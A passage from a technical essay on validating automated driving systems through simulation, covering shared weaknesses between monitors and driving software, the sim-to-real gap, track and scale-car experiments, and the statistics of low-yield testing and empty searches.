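Training could strengthen the dependence, because Waymo uses the Simulator and Critic to reward or penalise the Driver as it learns. The Driver learns to avoid what the Critic penalises, so the remaining failures will tend to be ones the Critic misses. This resembles the effect that Terrosi and colleagues observed, except that here the monitor takes part in the training. Sharing makes sense for finding problems among billions of simulated miles, but a low count of flagged runs from the same Critic is much weaker evidence that few remain. A developer should check that count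 with a monitor that had no role in training the Driver.

### Practical tests of independence

Testers can look for shared weaknesses in several ways:

- **Count joint errors.** Suppose that in 1,000 labelled runs with half-hidden pedestrians, the driving system overlooks the pedestrian in 50 and the monitor does so in 100. Independence predicts about 5 runs in which both do. If testers find 30, the monitor misses 60% of the driving system's errors.
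- **Compare failures from different systems.** If the monitor misses 10% of another company's driving failures but 60% of similar ones by its own company's driving system, the two probably share a weakness.
- **Insert faults.** Testers can delete the pedestrian from the driving system's list of objects while leaving the camera images unchanged. A monitor that depends on the list will accept the plan to drive on.
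- **Add an outside judge.** Human annotators, or a monitor with different sensors and training data, can examine a random sample of the runs that the usual monitor accepted. A sample of flagged runs would reveal only false alarms.

These tests need labels or people to provide them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a check that needs neither. It counts contradictions that two models share. If both models classify a path as safe and, when queried separately, both classify it as unsafe, both must be wrong at least once. The count gives a minimum for their shared error. But the check misses errors that both models make consistently, such as always failing to detect a pedestrian beside the van.

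A small number of failures is enough to detect large dependence. Among 20 real failures of the driving system, a monitor with a miss rate of 10% would typically miss 2, and one with a miss rate of 60% would typically miss 12. Reliably distinguishing a miss rate of 10% from one of 15% would take more than 300 failures, and a good driving system might need millions of random runs to produce that many.

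## Checking whether simulated failures happen on a real car

A monitor can judge a simulated run correctly and still mislead testers, because the same run might go differently on a road. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what would happen to a real car. Some failures happen only in the simulator, so engineers look for a fault that the car does not have. Other failures would happen on a real car but do not appear in the simulator. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call this second problem false confidence. Missed failures are usually more dangerous because nobody investigates a run that passed.

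Both errors could occur at the crossing. In the simulator, the version that reacts in half a second brakes at 6 m/s² and stops 2 m short of the pedestrian. If the real car can brake at only 5 m/s² there, it hits the pedestrian at 2 m/s. Or the simulated lidar might return too few points from a half-hidden person, so the driving system reacts 0.3 seconds later than it would on the road. The simulated car then hits the pedestrian, although the real one would have stopped.

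### Where the gap arises

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues divide a test into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated. Each part can also introduce an error:

| Part of the test | A possible error in the simulator | Effect at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Road and weather | The road is level, but the real one slopes down | The real car needs more room to stop |
| Other road users | The pedestrian walks at a steady 1 m/s | A real pedestrian may hesitate and confuse the planner |
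| Sensors | No glare from the van's windows | The real camera may detect the pedestrian later |
| Localization (working out where the car is) | The car always knows its exact position | A real car may begin slowing for a mapped crossing too late |
| Vehicle motion | The brakes respond at once | A delay of 0.2 seconds adds 2.4 m, more than the 2 m to spare |
| Computing hardware and timing | The software runs on a fast workstation | An extra 0.1 seconds on the car's computer adds 1.2 m |

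Engineers from several companies described similar problems in the interview study *In the Driver's Seat* (2026). They found lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour costly or difficult to reproduce. One pointed out that a neural network may behave differently after engineers convert and optimise it for the limited computer in a vehicle. Participants also thought the accuracy a simulator needs depends on the purpose of the test, so one that is good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception.

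### Repeating and varying the test

Staging a near-collision on a test track takes a lot of people and equipment, so testers should start with simpler checks, the simplest being to rerun the scenario in simulation. Ideally the result would be identical, but *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that results in the CARLA simulator varied significantly even when the starting conditions and events were the same. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues later found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA could give inconsistent results. The problem can be much smaller in other set-ups. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports inconsistent verdicts in 1% to 5% of tests, depending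 on how failure is defined.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel among the reasons the same simulated test can give different results. For example, an image might reach the driving system 0.05 seconds later in one run than in another. At 12 m/s, the car travels 0.6 m in that time, which can turn a near miss into a collision.

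The driving system can also respond differently to the same input. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) used a search to find failures of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, but many of them were not fully reproducible, and this variation in Apollo's responses was one of the main reasons.

A collision in 3 of 10 repeats may therefore be a real failure that would also happen only some of the time on a road. Testers should record how often it occurs instead of discarding the scenario as unreliable. They also need enough repeats, because a scenario that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of passing all ten.

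Testers can then change the scenario slightly to see whether the failure persists. The version of the driving system that brakes after 0.8 seconds has an avoidable collision whenever the pedestrian comes into view between 12 and 21.6 m ahead. Small errors in the simulator are unlikely to account for a failure over such a wide range. That range also makes the failure practical to stage on a track, where nobody can control a dummy pedestrian to the nearest centimetre. If a car hit the pedestrian at 20 m but stopped safely at 19.9 and 20.1 m, the cause might be a rendering fault in a few images.

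### Trying another simulator

A failure that depends on one simulator's physics or graphics may disappear in another. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping system that drove the same road in three simulators. It failed in Donkey and BeamNG but passed in Udacity. Engineers then have a reason to look for the cause of the disagreement, but a majority vote among the simulators would not establish what a real car would do.

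Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, use disagreements to decide which simulator to run. They pair a fast simulator, which gives the driving system exact positions, with a slower one that models physics and sensors in more detail. A failure that appears only in the fast simulator wastes search effort, while one that appears only in the detailed simulator is easy to miss. Their method works as follows:

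1. Run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and record whether the verdicts agree.
2. Train a classifier to predict agreement from the scenario's parameters, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance.
3. During the search, use the fast simulator where the classifier is confident that they will agree, and the detailed one everywhere else.

One test scenario was a pedestrian crossing in front of the car on a straight road. Across three scenarios, the method found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, and it needed 31% fewer runs in the detailed simulator, which was also used to confirm the failures.

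The detailed simulator can also differ from a real car, and two simulators can be wrong in the same way, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs were. If both assume good tyre grip at the crossing, both will show the car stopping, even if the real road is too slippery for it to stop in time.

### Real hardware in the loop

Testers can replace parts of the simulation with real equipment. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the car's actual computer receives simulated sensor data, so delays in its processing affect the result. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives in an empty space while its software receives images of a simulated street. A mixed-reality test uses the car's real sensor data and adds only some simulated objects, such as a pedestrian.

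Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared these methods using a small car on indoor tracks with obstacles. One driving system had separate parts for perception, planning and control. The other was a single neural network that turned camera images into driving commands. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a collision or off the road:

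| Driving system and track | Simulation | Real car, simulated images | Mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts, difficult track | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, difficult track | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator missed real failures in the first and third rows, and in the second it produced failures that did not happen on the real car. Putting a real car in the loop helped little while the images were still simulated. In the first row, two of the eight runs with this setup failed, but at a different obstacle from the fully real runs.

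To find the cause of the real failures, the researchers gave the first driving system the exact positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight runs, both in simulation and on the real track, so errors in perception had caused the failures. The simulator's model of the car was also inaccurate, but this mattered less than the sensors on this track. With the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% farther than the real one.

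Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row, but each row had three to eight runs at low speed, so this is only modest evidence about full-size cars. The inserted objects are also still simulated, so a virtual pedestrian who looks wrong in the camera image could cause or hide a failure.

### Staging failures on a test track

On a closed track, engineers can test the whole car with a dummy pedestrian, without putting a person in front of the car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested how well simulated results predicted track results. They used a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5 at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California.

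Researchers first used lidar scans and tens of thousands of photographs to build a copy of part of the test site in the LGSVL simulator. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then continues. A program varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of the car's centre, which is 2.1 m from its front bumper.

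About 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose seven of the tests to run on the track. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed but were similar to tests that failed, and two had passed, as had similar tests. A motorised platform pulled the dummy along the planned path. The equipment could not start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand when a timer ran out. Eight people needed half a day for setup and another half a day for about 25 runs.

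| Test | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Failed, 2 | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Near failures, 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Near failures, 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| Near failures, 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
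| Clearly safe, 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| Clearly safe, 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the 8 track runs that repeated simulated failures, 5 were unsafe, including one that ended in a collision with the dummy. Of the 15 that repeated simulated passes, 14 (93.3%) were safe. If the simulator had no predictive value and the runs were independent, there would be a less than 1% chance that at least 5 of the 6 unsafe runs would be repeats of simulated failures.

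The simulation was therefore useful for choosing track tests, but the percentages are very uncertain. A result of 5 out of 8 is compatible with a true rate between about 24% and 91%, and 14 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate between about 68% and 99.8%. These ranges are calculated as if repeated runs of the same test were independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

The most worrying result came from a test in which the distance was 5.85 m in simulation but 1.94 m in one track run. The simulated distance was larger than in one of the clearly safe tests, so it would not have been enough to identify the test as risky. Fremont and colleagues had classed the test as marginal because similar scenarios failed, which supports testing variations of a scenario before trusting a pass.

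Testers should not rely too much on the 93.3% either, because a simulator produces far more passes than failures. If only 2% of the roughly 1,270 simulated passes were unsafe on the track, there would be about 25 hidden failures, as many as the simulation found. Testers would miss these if they staged only the simulated failures, so they should also stage a sample of the passes.

#### Causes of the differences

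Fremont and colleagues considered several sources of error, including the car's starting position, the dummy's timing, the lidar data and the computer that ran Apollo. They fed the dummy's actual timing from four track runs back into the simulator and ran each case five times. On average along the path, the simulated and real cars were about 0.9 to 1.4 m apart, while the repeated simulations differed from each other by about 0.2 to 0.4 m, so random variation between simulations was too small to explain most of the gap. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not accurately model a slight uphill slope.

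The track logs suggested three causes for the six unsafe runs. In four, Apollo's planner switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

The collision and one of the planning failures came from the same test. To confirm a failure found in simulation, engineers therefore need to reproduce the collision and also compare what the driving system detected, predicted and planned on the track with what it did in simulation. If weak brakes caused a track collision at the crossing, for example, the collision would not confirm that the driving system mistakes pedestrians for vans.

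### Which failures transferred to a small car

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared many more failures by using a 1:16 scale car and a simulated copy of it. Three neural networks had to keep the car in its lane on an 11 m indoor track. The researchers altered the camera images in 19 ways, such as adding noise, blur or artificial fog, each at five strengths. They also used adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a network steer the wrong way. In total, they ran 642 laps.

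| Change to the images | Laps with a failure, simulation | Laps with a failure, real car |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 45 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| Blur | 54 of 75 | 62 of 75 |
| Artificial weather | 56 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour | 27 of 45 | 38 of 45 |
| Lower image quality | 15 of 45 | 10 of 45 |
| Adversarial changes | 32 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Excluding adversarial images, the number of failures was similar in simulation (197) and on the real car (206). But on 191 laps the real car left the track and could not return, compared with 152 laps in simulation. Blur and changed lighting caused more failures on the real car, but adversarial images caused fewer, perhaps because noise in real images disrupted the carefully designed changes.

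Simulation and the real car agree less when laps are matched individually than when totals are compared. For 165 of the 285 ordinary image changes (58%), the result was equally severe in both settings. It was worse on the real car for 76 and worse in simulation for 44. No adversarial change had a worse result on the real car than in simulation.

Stocco and colleagues trained separate copies of each network on simulated and real images, so some of the differences may come from training rather than from the simulator. The real car also had delays, friction and a battery whose voltage changed, all of which are hard to simulate.

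In a comparison of ordinary laps, the distributions of steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between simulation and reality, but the car's positions in the lane were not. Testers should therefore check how the whole car behaves, because a test of the steering commands alone would have missed this difference.

Stocco and colleagues also looked for a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat on the real car. They ran each network several times on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and used the variation in its steering as a measure of uncertainty. Of 86 laps that passed in simulation, 25 failed on the real car. Repeating only the 42 laps with above-median uncertainty would have found 21 of those 25 failures. The method won't help when a network is wrong but its uncertainty is low, for example when it mistakes a pedestrian for part of a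 van.

### Realistic images and valid verdicts

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap, chosen from 4,195 publications. Of these, 179 (76%) tried to reduce the gap, and some of those also measured it. Camera perception was the most common individual target, with 56 studies. Seven studies addressed localization, but none made it their main focus.

The review sorts measurements into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies reported measurements from at least two families, nine from at least three, and three from all four. A study that measures only sensor data can show that simulated images have become more realistic, but not that the car passes and fails the same tests in simulation as in reality. Even a study that measures both images and collisions may not test whether the images caused the collisions.

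A simulator that assumes braking of 6 m/s² when the real car manages 5 m/s² will give the wrong verdict, even if a world model generates images of the crossing that nobody can tell from photographs. A better image of the parked van may not change the result if the driving system already recognised the van. A neural network may also respond differently to two images that look the same to a person.

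To check whether a simulated pass or failure also happens on a real car, testers need to use the same driving system, matching scenarios and the same definition of failure in both settings. They can then count the passes and failures in each, paying particular attention to scenarios on the border between passing and failing, where a small error can reverse the result.

### Recent measurements on full-size vehicles

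In the review, 76 studies used full-size vehicles, but many used them to develop or run a test rather than to check its result. Two experiments from November 2026 show how much the agreement between simulated and real-car results depends on what testers compare.

*Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan et al., 2026) compared two versions of ReCogDrive, a driving model, on a full-size electric van. Further training had improved the newer version's results in simulation. Each version drove the van along a 144 m route with a left curve, at no more than 4 m/s. The researchers ran the versions in pairs and in random order, and the safety driver did not know which was which. The newer version got farther in all six pairs. If the two versions were equally good, this would happen by chance once in 64 times.

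The simulator had therefore ranked the versions correctly, but neither completed the curve, so the improvement in simulation was no evidence that the van could drive the route. A simulator's ranking may also sometimes be wrong. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) recommends checking for cases where the system that did better in simulation does worse on the track.

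*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a simulated and a real vehicle making a sharp spinning turn. The largest angle between the vehicle's heading and its direction of travel was about 85° in simulation and 87.6° in reality. But the simulated vehicle turned at up to 208° per second and the real one at up to 40° per second, mostly because their speeds differed. The simulation would therefore have seemed very accurate if judged only by the angle, but not if judged by the turning rate.

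#### Combining real and simulated runs

If simulated and real results are related, testers can use many simulated runs to make a small number of real ones more informative. *Sim2Val* (2025) does this with control variates, a standard statistical method. Suppose testers run *n* scenarios both on a track and in simulation, and a much larger number *N* only in simulation. Their estimate of the average result on the track is

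*μ̂* = *ȳ*ₙ + *β* (*x̄*_N − *x̄*ₙ)

Here *ȳ*ₙ is the average of the real runs, *x̄*ₙ the average of the matching simulated runs, and *x̄*_N the average of the large simulated set. The factor *β* describes how much the real result typically changes when the simulated one does. If the *n* scenarios happened to be easier than average in simulation, the second term corrects the estimate.

With the best *β* and a very large *N*, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − *ρ*² times its original value, where *ρ* is the correlation between real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance to 19%, so 20 track runs give an estimate as precise as about 105 would without simulation. In Fremont and colleagues' 23 track runs, the correlation between the simulated and real distances was only about 0.5, which would make those runs equivalent to about 31. *Sim2Val* therefore also trains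 a model to convert simulated measurements into better predictions of real ones, but testers still need enough matched runs to train it.

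## What a simulator that rarely finds failures is worth

In the truck experiment, which tested a single risky manoeuvre, the diffusion model had a yield of about 1.7%, so about one run in 60 revealed a real failure. A simulator that tests a mature driving system on many kinds of street may have a far lower yield. If one run in 100,000 reveals a real failure, the developer pays for 100,000 runs, on average, to find each one, and a manager could reasonably ask whether to switch the simulator off.

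### The argument for low-yield testing

Once testers confirm that a simulated failure also happens on a real car, they know the driving system has a defect, no matter how many simulation runs it took to find the failure.

The failed run also hurts nobody, and engineers can repeat it. They can rerun the approach to the crossing where the driving system mistook the pedestrian for part of the van, and record what each part of the software computed at every step. After a real collision, they would first have to reconstruct the scene.

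Testers can often find more failures by varying one they have already found. Waymo's *how do we prepare for rare and odd* (2016) describes tests in which people stepped slowly or suddenly in front of the car. Engineers then changed details in simulation, such as the pedestrian's height or angle of approach, to turn one case into hundreds or thousands. For the version that brakes after 0.8 seconds, the avoidable collisions occur at distances between 12 and 21.6 m. If testers vary the distance evenly between 10 and 30 m and the driving system makes the same mistake each time, about 48% of the new runs will end in an avoidable collision. At that rate, testers would find another hundred failures in about 200 runs, even though the first may have taken 100,000.

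Cheap automated tests can also find defects that road testing misses. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) describes robustness tests that feed an autonomous system random combinations of valid and exceptional values while a monitor checks for failures. These tests commonly found defects that extensive field testing had missed, including basic design faults and missing backups for necessary components.

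### The cost of finding one failure

Suppose a defect causes a failure once in 10 million road miles. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week will have this failure about once every five weeks, with passengers on board and other people on the street. Suppose also that a simulator triggers the same failure once in 100,000 runs, at 5 cents a run. Finding it in simulation costs $5,000 on average. The simulator can start each run close to a dangerous moment, so one run is as likely to trigger the failure as about 100 miles of driving.

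If a simulator triggers a failure once every 100,000 runs on average, there is still a 37% chance that 100,000 runs won't trigger it at all. A developer who wants a 95% chance of finding the failure needs about 300,000 runs, which would cost about $15,000.

Simulation saves even more time after a repair. To show with 95% confidence that the failure now occurs less than once in 10 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 30 million miles without a recurrence, which would take 15 weeks. In simulation, engineers can rerun the original failure and a thousand variations for about $50. These runs quickly reveal a repair that doesn't work, but they don't measure the failure rate on the road.

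A higher yield doesn't necessarily make a simulator more useful. A search method might cause a real failure in 5% of its runs but nearly always repeat the same one, such as a pedestrian stepping out late. If only one in 10,000 of its failures reveals a new defect, it needs 200,000 runs per new defect. A simulator with a yield of one in 100,000 needs half as many runs if every failure it finds reveals a new defect, and engineers don't have to sort through thousands of duplicates.

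### Updating on an empty search

Most batches of runs from a simulator that rarely finds failures will contain none. Anthony Corso, who led the survey of black-box testing methods, said in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) that the longer such methods search without finding a failure, "the greater our confidence grows in the system's overall safety". How much it should grow depends on how likely the test was to catch a defect if there was one.

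Imagine 100 driving systems, 50 of which have a particular defect. A test that catches the defect 10% of the time will detect it in 5 of them. That leaves 95 systems with an empty result, and 45 of these have the defect, so the probability falls only from 50% to 47%. A test that catches 90% leaves 55 systems with an empty result, 5 of them defective, and the probability falls to 9%. In general, if *π* is the probability of a defect before the test and *d* the chance that the test would catch it, the probability after an empty result is

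*π*′ = *π*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *πd*)

| Chance that the test catches the defect | Probability after an empty result, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 9% |
| 41% | 37% | 6% |
| 63% | 27% | 4% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.1% |

More runs raise *d* only if the simulator can produce the failure at all. If testers are certain that it can, at an average rate of one in 100,000 runs, then 100,000 runs without a failure lower the probability from 50% to 27%, and 300,000 lower it to about 5%. But the failure might depend on glare from the van's windows. If testers think there is only a 10% chance that the simulator reproduces such glare well enough, *d* can never exceed 10%, and even a billion runs without a failure would leave the probability at 47%.

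Testers can estimate *d* by running old software versions with known defects and counting how many the simulator reveals. If it reveals 2 out of 20, the estimate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Known defects may also be easier to find than unknown ones, because someone has already found them.

A search that finds no failures should never reduce the estimated risk to zero. Werling and colleagues use a formula that starts from the assumption that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *k* failures in *n* independent trials, the estimate is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), so 100,000 trials without a failure give an estimate of about 1 in 100,000. The trials have to represent the conditions that the estimate covers, and a search method's runs usually don't.

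### Combining weak simulators

If a simulator catches only 10% of defects, testers can add more simulators. Five independent simulators that each catch 10% of defects have a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of all missing a given defect, so together they catch 41%. If testers initially put the probability of a defect at 50% and all five simulators find nothing, that probability falls to 37%.

Real simulators are seldom independent. Suppose none of the five can reproduce half of the defects, for example because they all draw reflections badly, and each catches 20% of the rest. Each still catches 10% overall, but together they catch only 34%. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, showed that the value of such a combination depends on how effective each method is and on how far the methods depend on one another. The extremes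 for five simulators that each catch 10% are far apart:

| What the five simulators catch | Defects caught together | Probability after five empty searches, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All the same 10% | 10% | 47% |
| 20% of one half, none of the other half | 34% | 40% |
| Independent 10% shares | 41% | 37% |
| Five separate 10% shares | 50% | 33% |

It therefore makes sense to choose simulators with different strengths. A second simulator with the same graphics software would add little to the first, while one with crude graphics but an accurate model of the brakes might catch a different set of defects. For the same reason, running one simulator five times as long is a poor substitute for running five different ones.

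These figures assume that testers investigate a failure if any of the simulators produces it. Testers can instead require simulators to agree, which reduces false alarms. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tested a lane-keeping system in two general-purpose simulators and prioritized failures that occurred in both. The pair predicted failures in a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of a particular vehicle, better than either simulator alone. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* found that, on average, 47% of the failures found with one simulator also occurred in the others. The share was 70% when the search used two simulators at once and 65% when testers combined the results of two separate searches.

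A rule that requires simulators to agree can discard rare failures. If only one of the five simulators can reproduce the glare that hides the pedestrian, for example, the other four will show a safe stop. Testers can use agreement to decide which failures to review first, but they should also review some that appeared in only one simulator.

### Estimating what remains unfound

Repeated failures contain information about the ones testers haven't found. Suppose testers have confirmed 40 failures and grouped them into failure modes, so that failures with the same cause belong together. Twelve of the 40 belong to modes that have come up only once. The chance that the next failure will reveal a new mode is then about

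*n*₁ / *n* = 12 / 40 = 30%

where *n*₁ is the number of modes seen once and *n* is the number of failures. To see why, take each of the 40 failures in turn and imagine that it had come last. If its mode appears more than once, the testers would already have had an example of it. Only the 12 one-off failures would have been new.

*STADS* (2018) applies this method, the Good–Turing estimator, to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a piece of software. To estimate the chance that the next input will follow a new path through the code, it divides the number of paths that only one input has followed by the total number of inputs. In one example, the estimate was 7 in a million after 12 hours. This is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new security flaw.

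Testers can make the same conversion for driving. If the 40 failures took 4 million runs, the chance that the next run reveals a new failure mode is about 12 in 4 million, or 3 in a million. At 5 cents a run, finding the next new mode will cost about $16,700 in computing, compared with $5,000 for the next failure of any kind.

With only 40 failures, the estimate has a standard error of around 10 percentage points. It also doesn't give the number of undiscovered modes, because the missing 30% could consist of 30 modes that each account for 1% of failures or 3,000 that each account for 0.01%. The estimate also depends on how engineers group failures. If they decide that six of the one-off failures have the same cause, it falls to 15%.

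The estimate also requires independent tests under the same conditions. A stress-testing program that has found one easy collision may produce it 40 times, so no failure mode appears exactly once and the estimate falls to zero. A search that rewards variety could make the estimate too high. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) reports that earlier research on fuzzers that learn from their own results found that existing methods greatly underestimated the remaining risk. Testers can reduce this problem by drawing some scenarios at random throughout testing and basing the estimate on those runs, although failures will accumulate slowly when the yield is low.

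Even a perfect estimate would cover only the failure modes that the simulator and generator can produce.

### The cost of review

Computing may cost less than checking the monitor's alarms. Suppose the monitor raises 1,000 alarms for every real failure, and an engineer needs ten minutes to check each alarm. Checking them takes 167 hours and costs about $10,000 at $60 an hour. That raises the cost per confirmed failure from $5,000 to $15,000, before any tests on a track.

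In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) consider false alarms (simulated failures that never happen on a road) more tolerable than missed hazards. But many false alarms can take up so much time that engineers never get to the real failure.

Automatic checks can reduce the work. Suppose testers rerun each flagged scenario ten times, and keep it only if the failure recurs often enough. This removes 90% of the false alarms but also 20% of the real failures:

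| Cost per real failure | Without reruns | With reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Original runs | $5,000 | $6,250 |
| Reruns | – | $625 |
| Review | $10,000 | $1,260 |
| Total | $15,000 | about $8,100 |

The testers save almost half the money. The 20% they lose will mostly be failures that happen only some of the time, so an engineer should review a small sample of the discarded alarms.

### Defects that almost never appear on the road

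A simulator can also find real defects that hardly matter. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with Edward Adams's analysis of failures in IBM software that customers reported between 1975 and 1980. Adams estimated how often each underlying fault would cause a failure. Zhao and colleagues write that over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which causes a failure once in 5,000 years of operation on average. If scenario-based tests find only such bugs, fixing them may improve safety less than fixing a smaller number of "5-year bugs" that ordinary driving would reveal.

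Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, gives the same figure of over 60%, but it seems to combine two groups. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, reproduce Adams's data for nine IBM products, with these averages:

| Average time between failures from one fault | Share of fixes | Share of failures a typical user would meet |
|---|---|---|
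| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

Only a third of the faults were in the 5,000-year group, and the 61.6% figure also includes the 1,580-year group. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) also puts the share at one third, for faults that cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation. The correction hardly weakens the argument, because the two rarest groups account for 61.6% of the fixes but only 2.9% of the failures, while the two most frequent account for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures.

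Cobb and Mills calculate from these data that tests drawn from expected use increase the average time between failures about 21 times as effectively as tests designed to cover every path through a program. They also report that Adams traced most failures to attempts to fix earlier ones.

Rare defects matter more in a driving system for two reasons. A large fleet accumulates years of operation quickly, so a defect that causes one failure per 5,000 years of operation would cause about one a year among 5,000 cars in constant use. The table also counts all failures equally, but a driving system's failure can kill someone.

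Rare defects also cause a larger share of failures once developers have fixed the common ones. In Adams's data, about 9% of the faults each caused a failure at least once in 50 years, and fixing them would remove about 85% of the failures. The two rarest groups of faults would then cause 19% of the remaining failures, compared with 2.9% of all failures before the fixes. This is another reason to start with random tests on realistic traffic and search for rarer defects later.

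#### When targeted tests do worse than random ones

Zhao and colleagues adapt a model that Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues published in 1998, which judges a testing method by how reliable the software is after testers have fixed what they found. In the simplest version, the driving system has one defect, which causes a failure in a fraction *q* of ordinary scenarios. Testers run *t* scenarios, and if they find the defect, they fix it completely. With random scenarios, the average risk left after testing is

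*q*(1 − *q*)ᵗ

Alternatively, testers divide all scenarios into kinds and run *t*ᵢ tests of each. If *d*ᵢ is the chance that one test of kind *i* reveals the defect, the average risk left is

*q* × (1 − *d*₁)^*t*₁ × (1 − *d*₂)^*t*₂ × … × (1 − *d*ₙ)^*t*ₙ

Suppose there are 100 kinds of scenario and a budget of 100,000 runs, which the testers either draw at random from traffic or divide equally, with 1,000 runs for each kind. The defect affects only approaches to a crossing with a hidden pedestrian, and it causes a failure in one of every 100,000 scenarios overall. The result depends on how common such crossings are:

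| Crossings with a hidden pedestrian | Failures at these crossings | Chance of finding the defect, random runs | Chance, equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of traffic | 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 20% of traffic | 1 in 20,000 | 63% | 5% |

Equal division works better when the dangerous kind of scenario makes up a smaller share of traffic than of the test plan, where its share is 1%. In the second row, the testers spend 99% of their runs on scenarios in which this defect can't cause a failure. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better.

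Their model assumes that both approaches are equally likely to reveal the defect within each kind of scenario. A good search method could do better than 5% in the second row by looking for the most dangerous distances and speeds within each kind, while a poor one could do worse than random sampling in both rows.

#### Matching the real failure rate

Zhao and colleagues also propose a test of whether a simulator is accurate enough to estimate risk. The simulator passes if, at a chosen level of confidence, its failure rate differs from the real one by less than a chosen tolerance. In their invented example, 500 road scenarios contain 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%, while 2,000 simulated scenarios contain 45, a rate of 2.25%. The test requires 95% confidence that the rates differ by less than 2 percentage points. The simulator fails because the calculated confidence is about 83%, and doubling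 the number of simulated runs raises it to only about 91%. After engineers improve the simulator, its rate is 2.9% and it passes.

This test is much less useful for rare failures. A few hundred road scenarios will usually contain no serious failure, so a simulator that never produces one would match them perfectly. The simulated and real failure rates can also agree even when the failures have different causes, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. If a simulator fails this test, runs that find no failures lose most of their value, but the simulator can still be worth running to find defects because testers can confirm each failure separately.

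### Empty searches as evidence of safety

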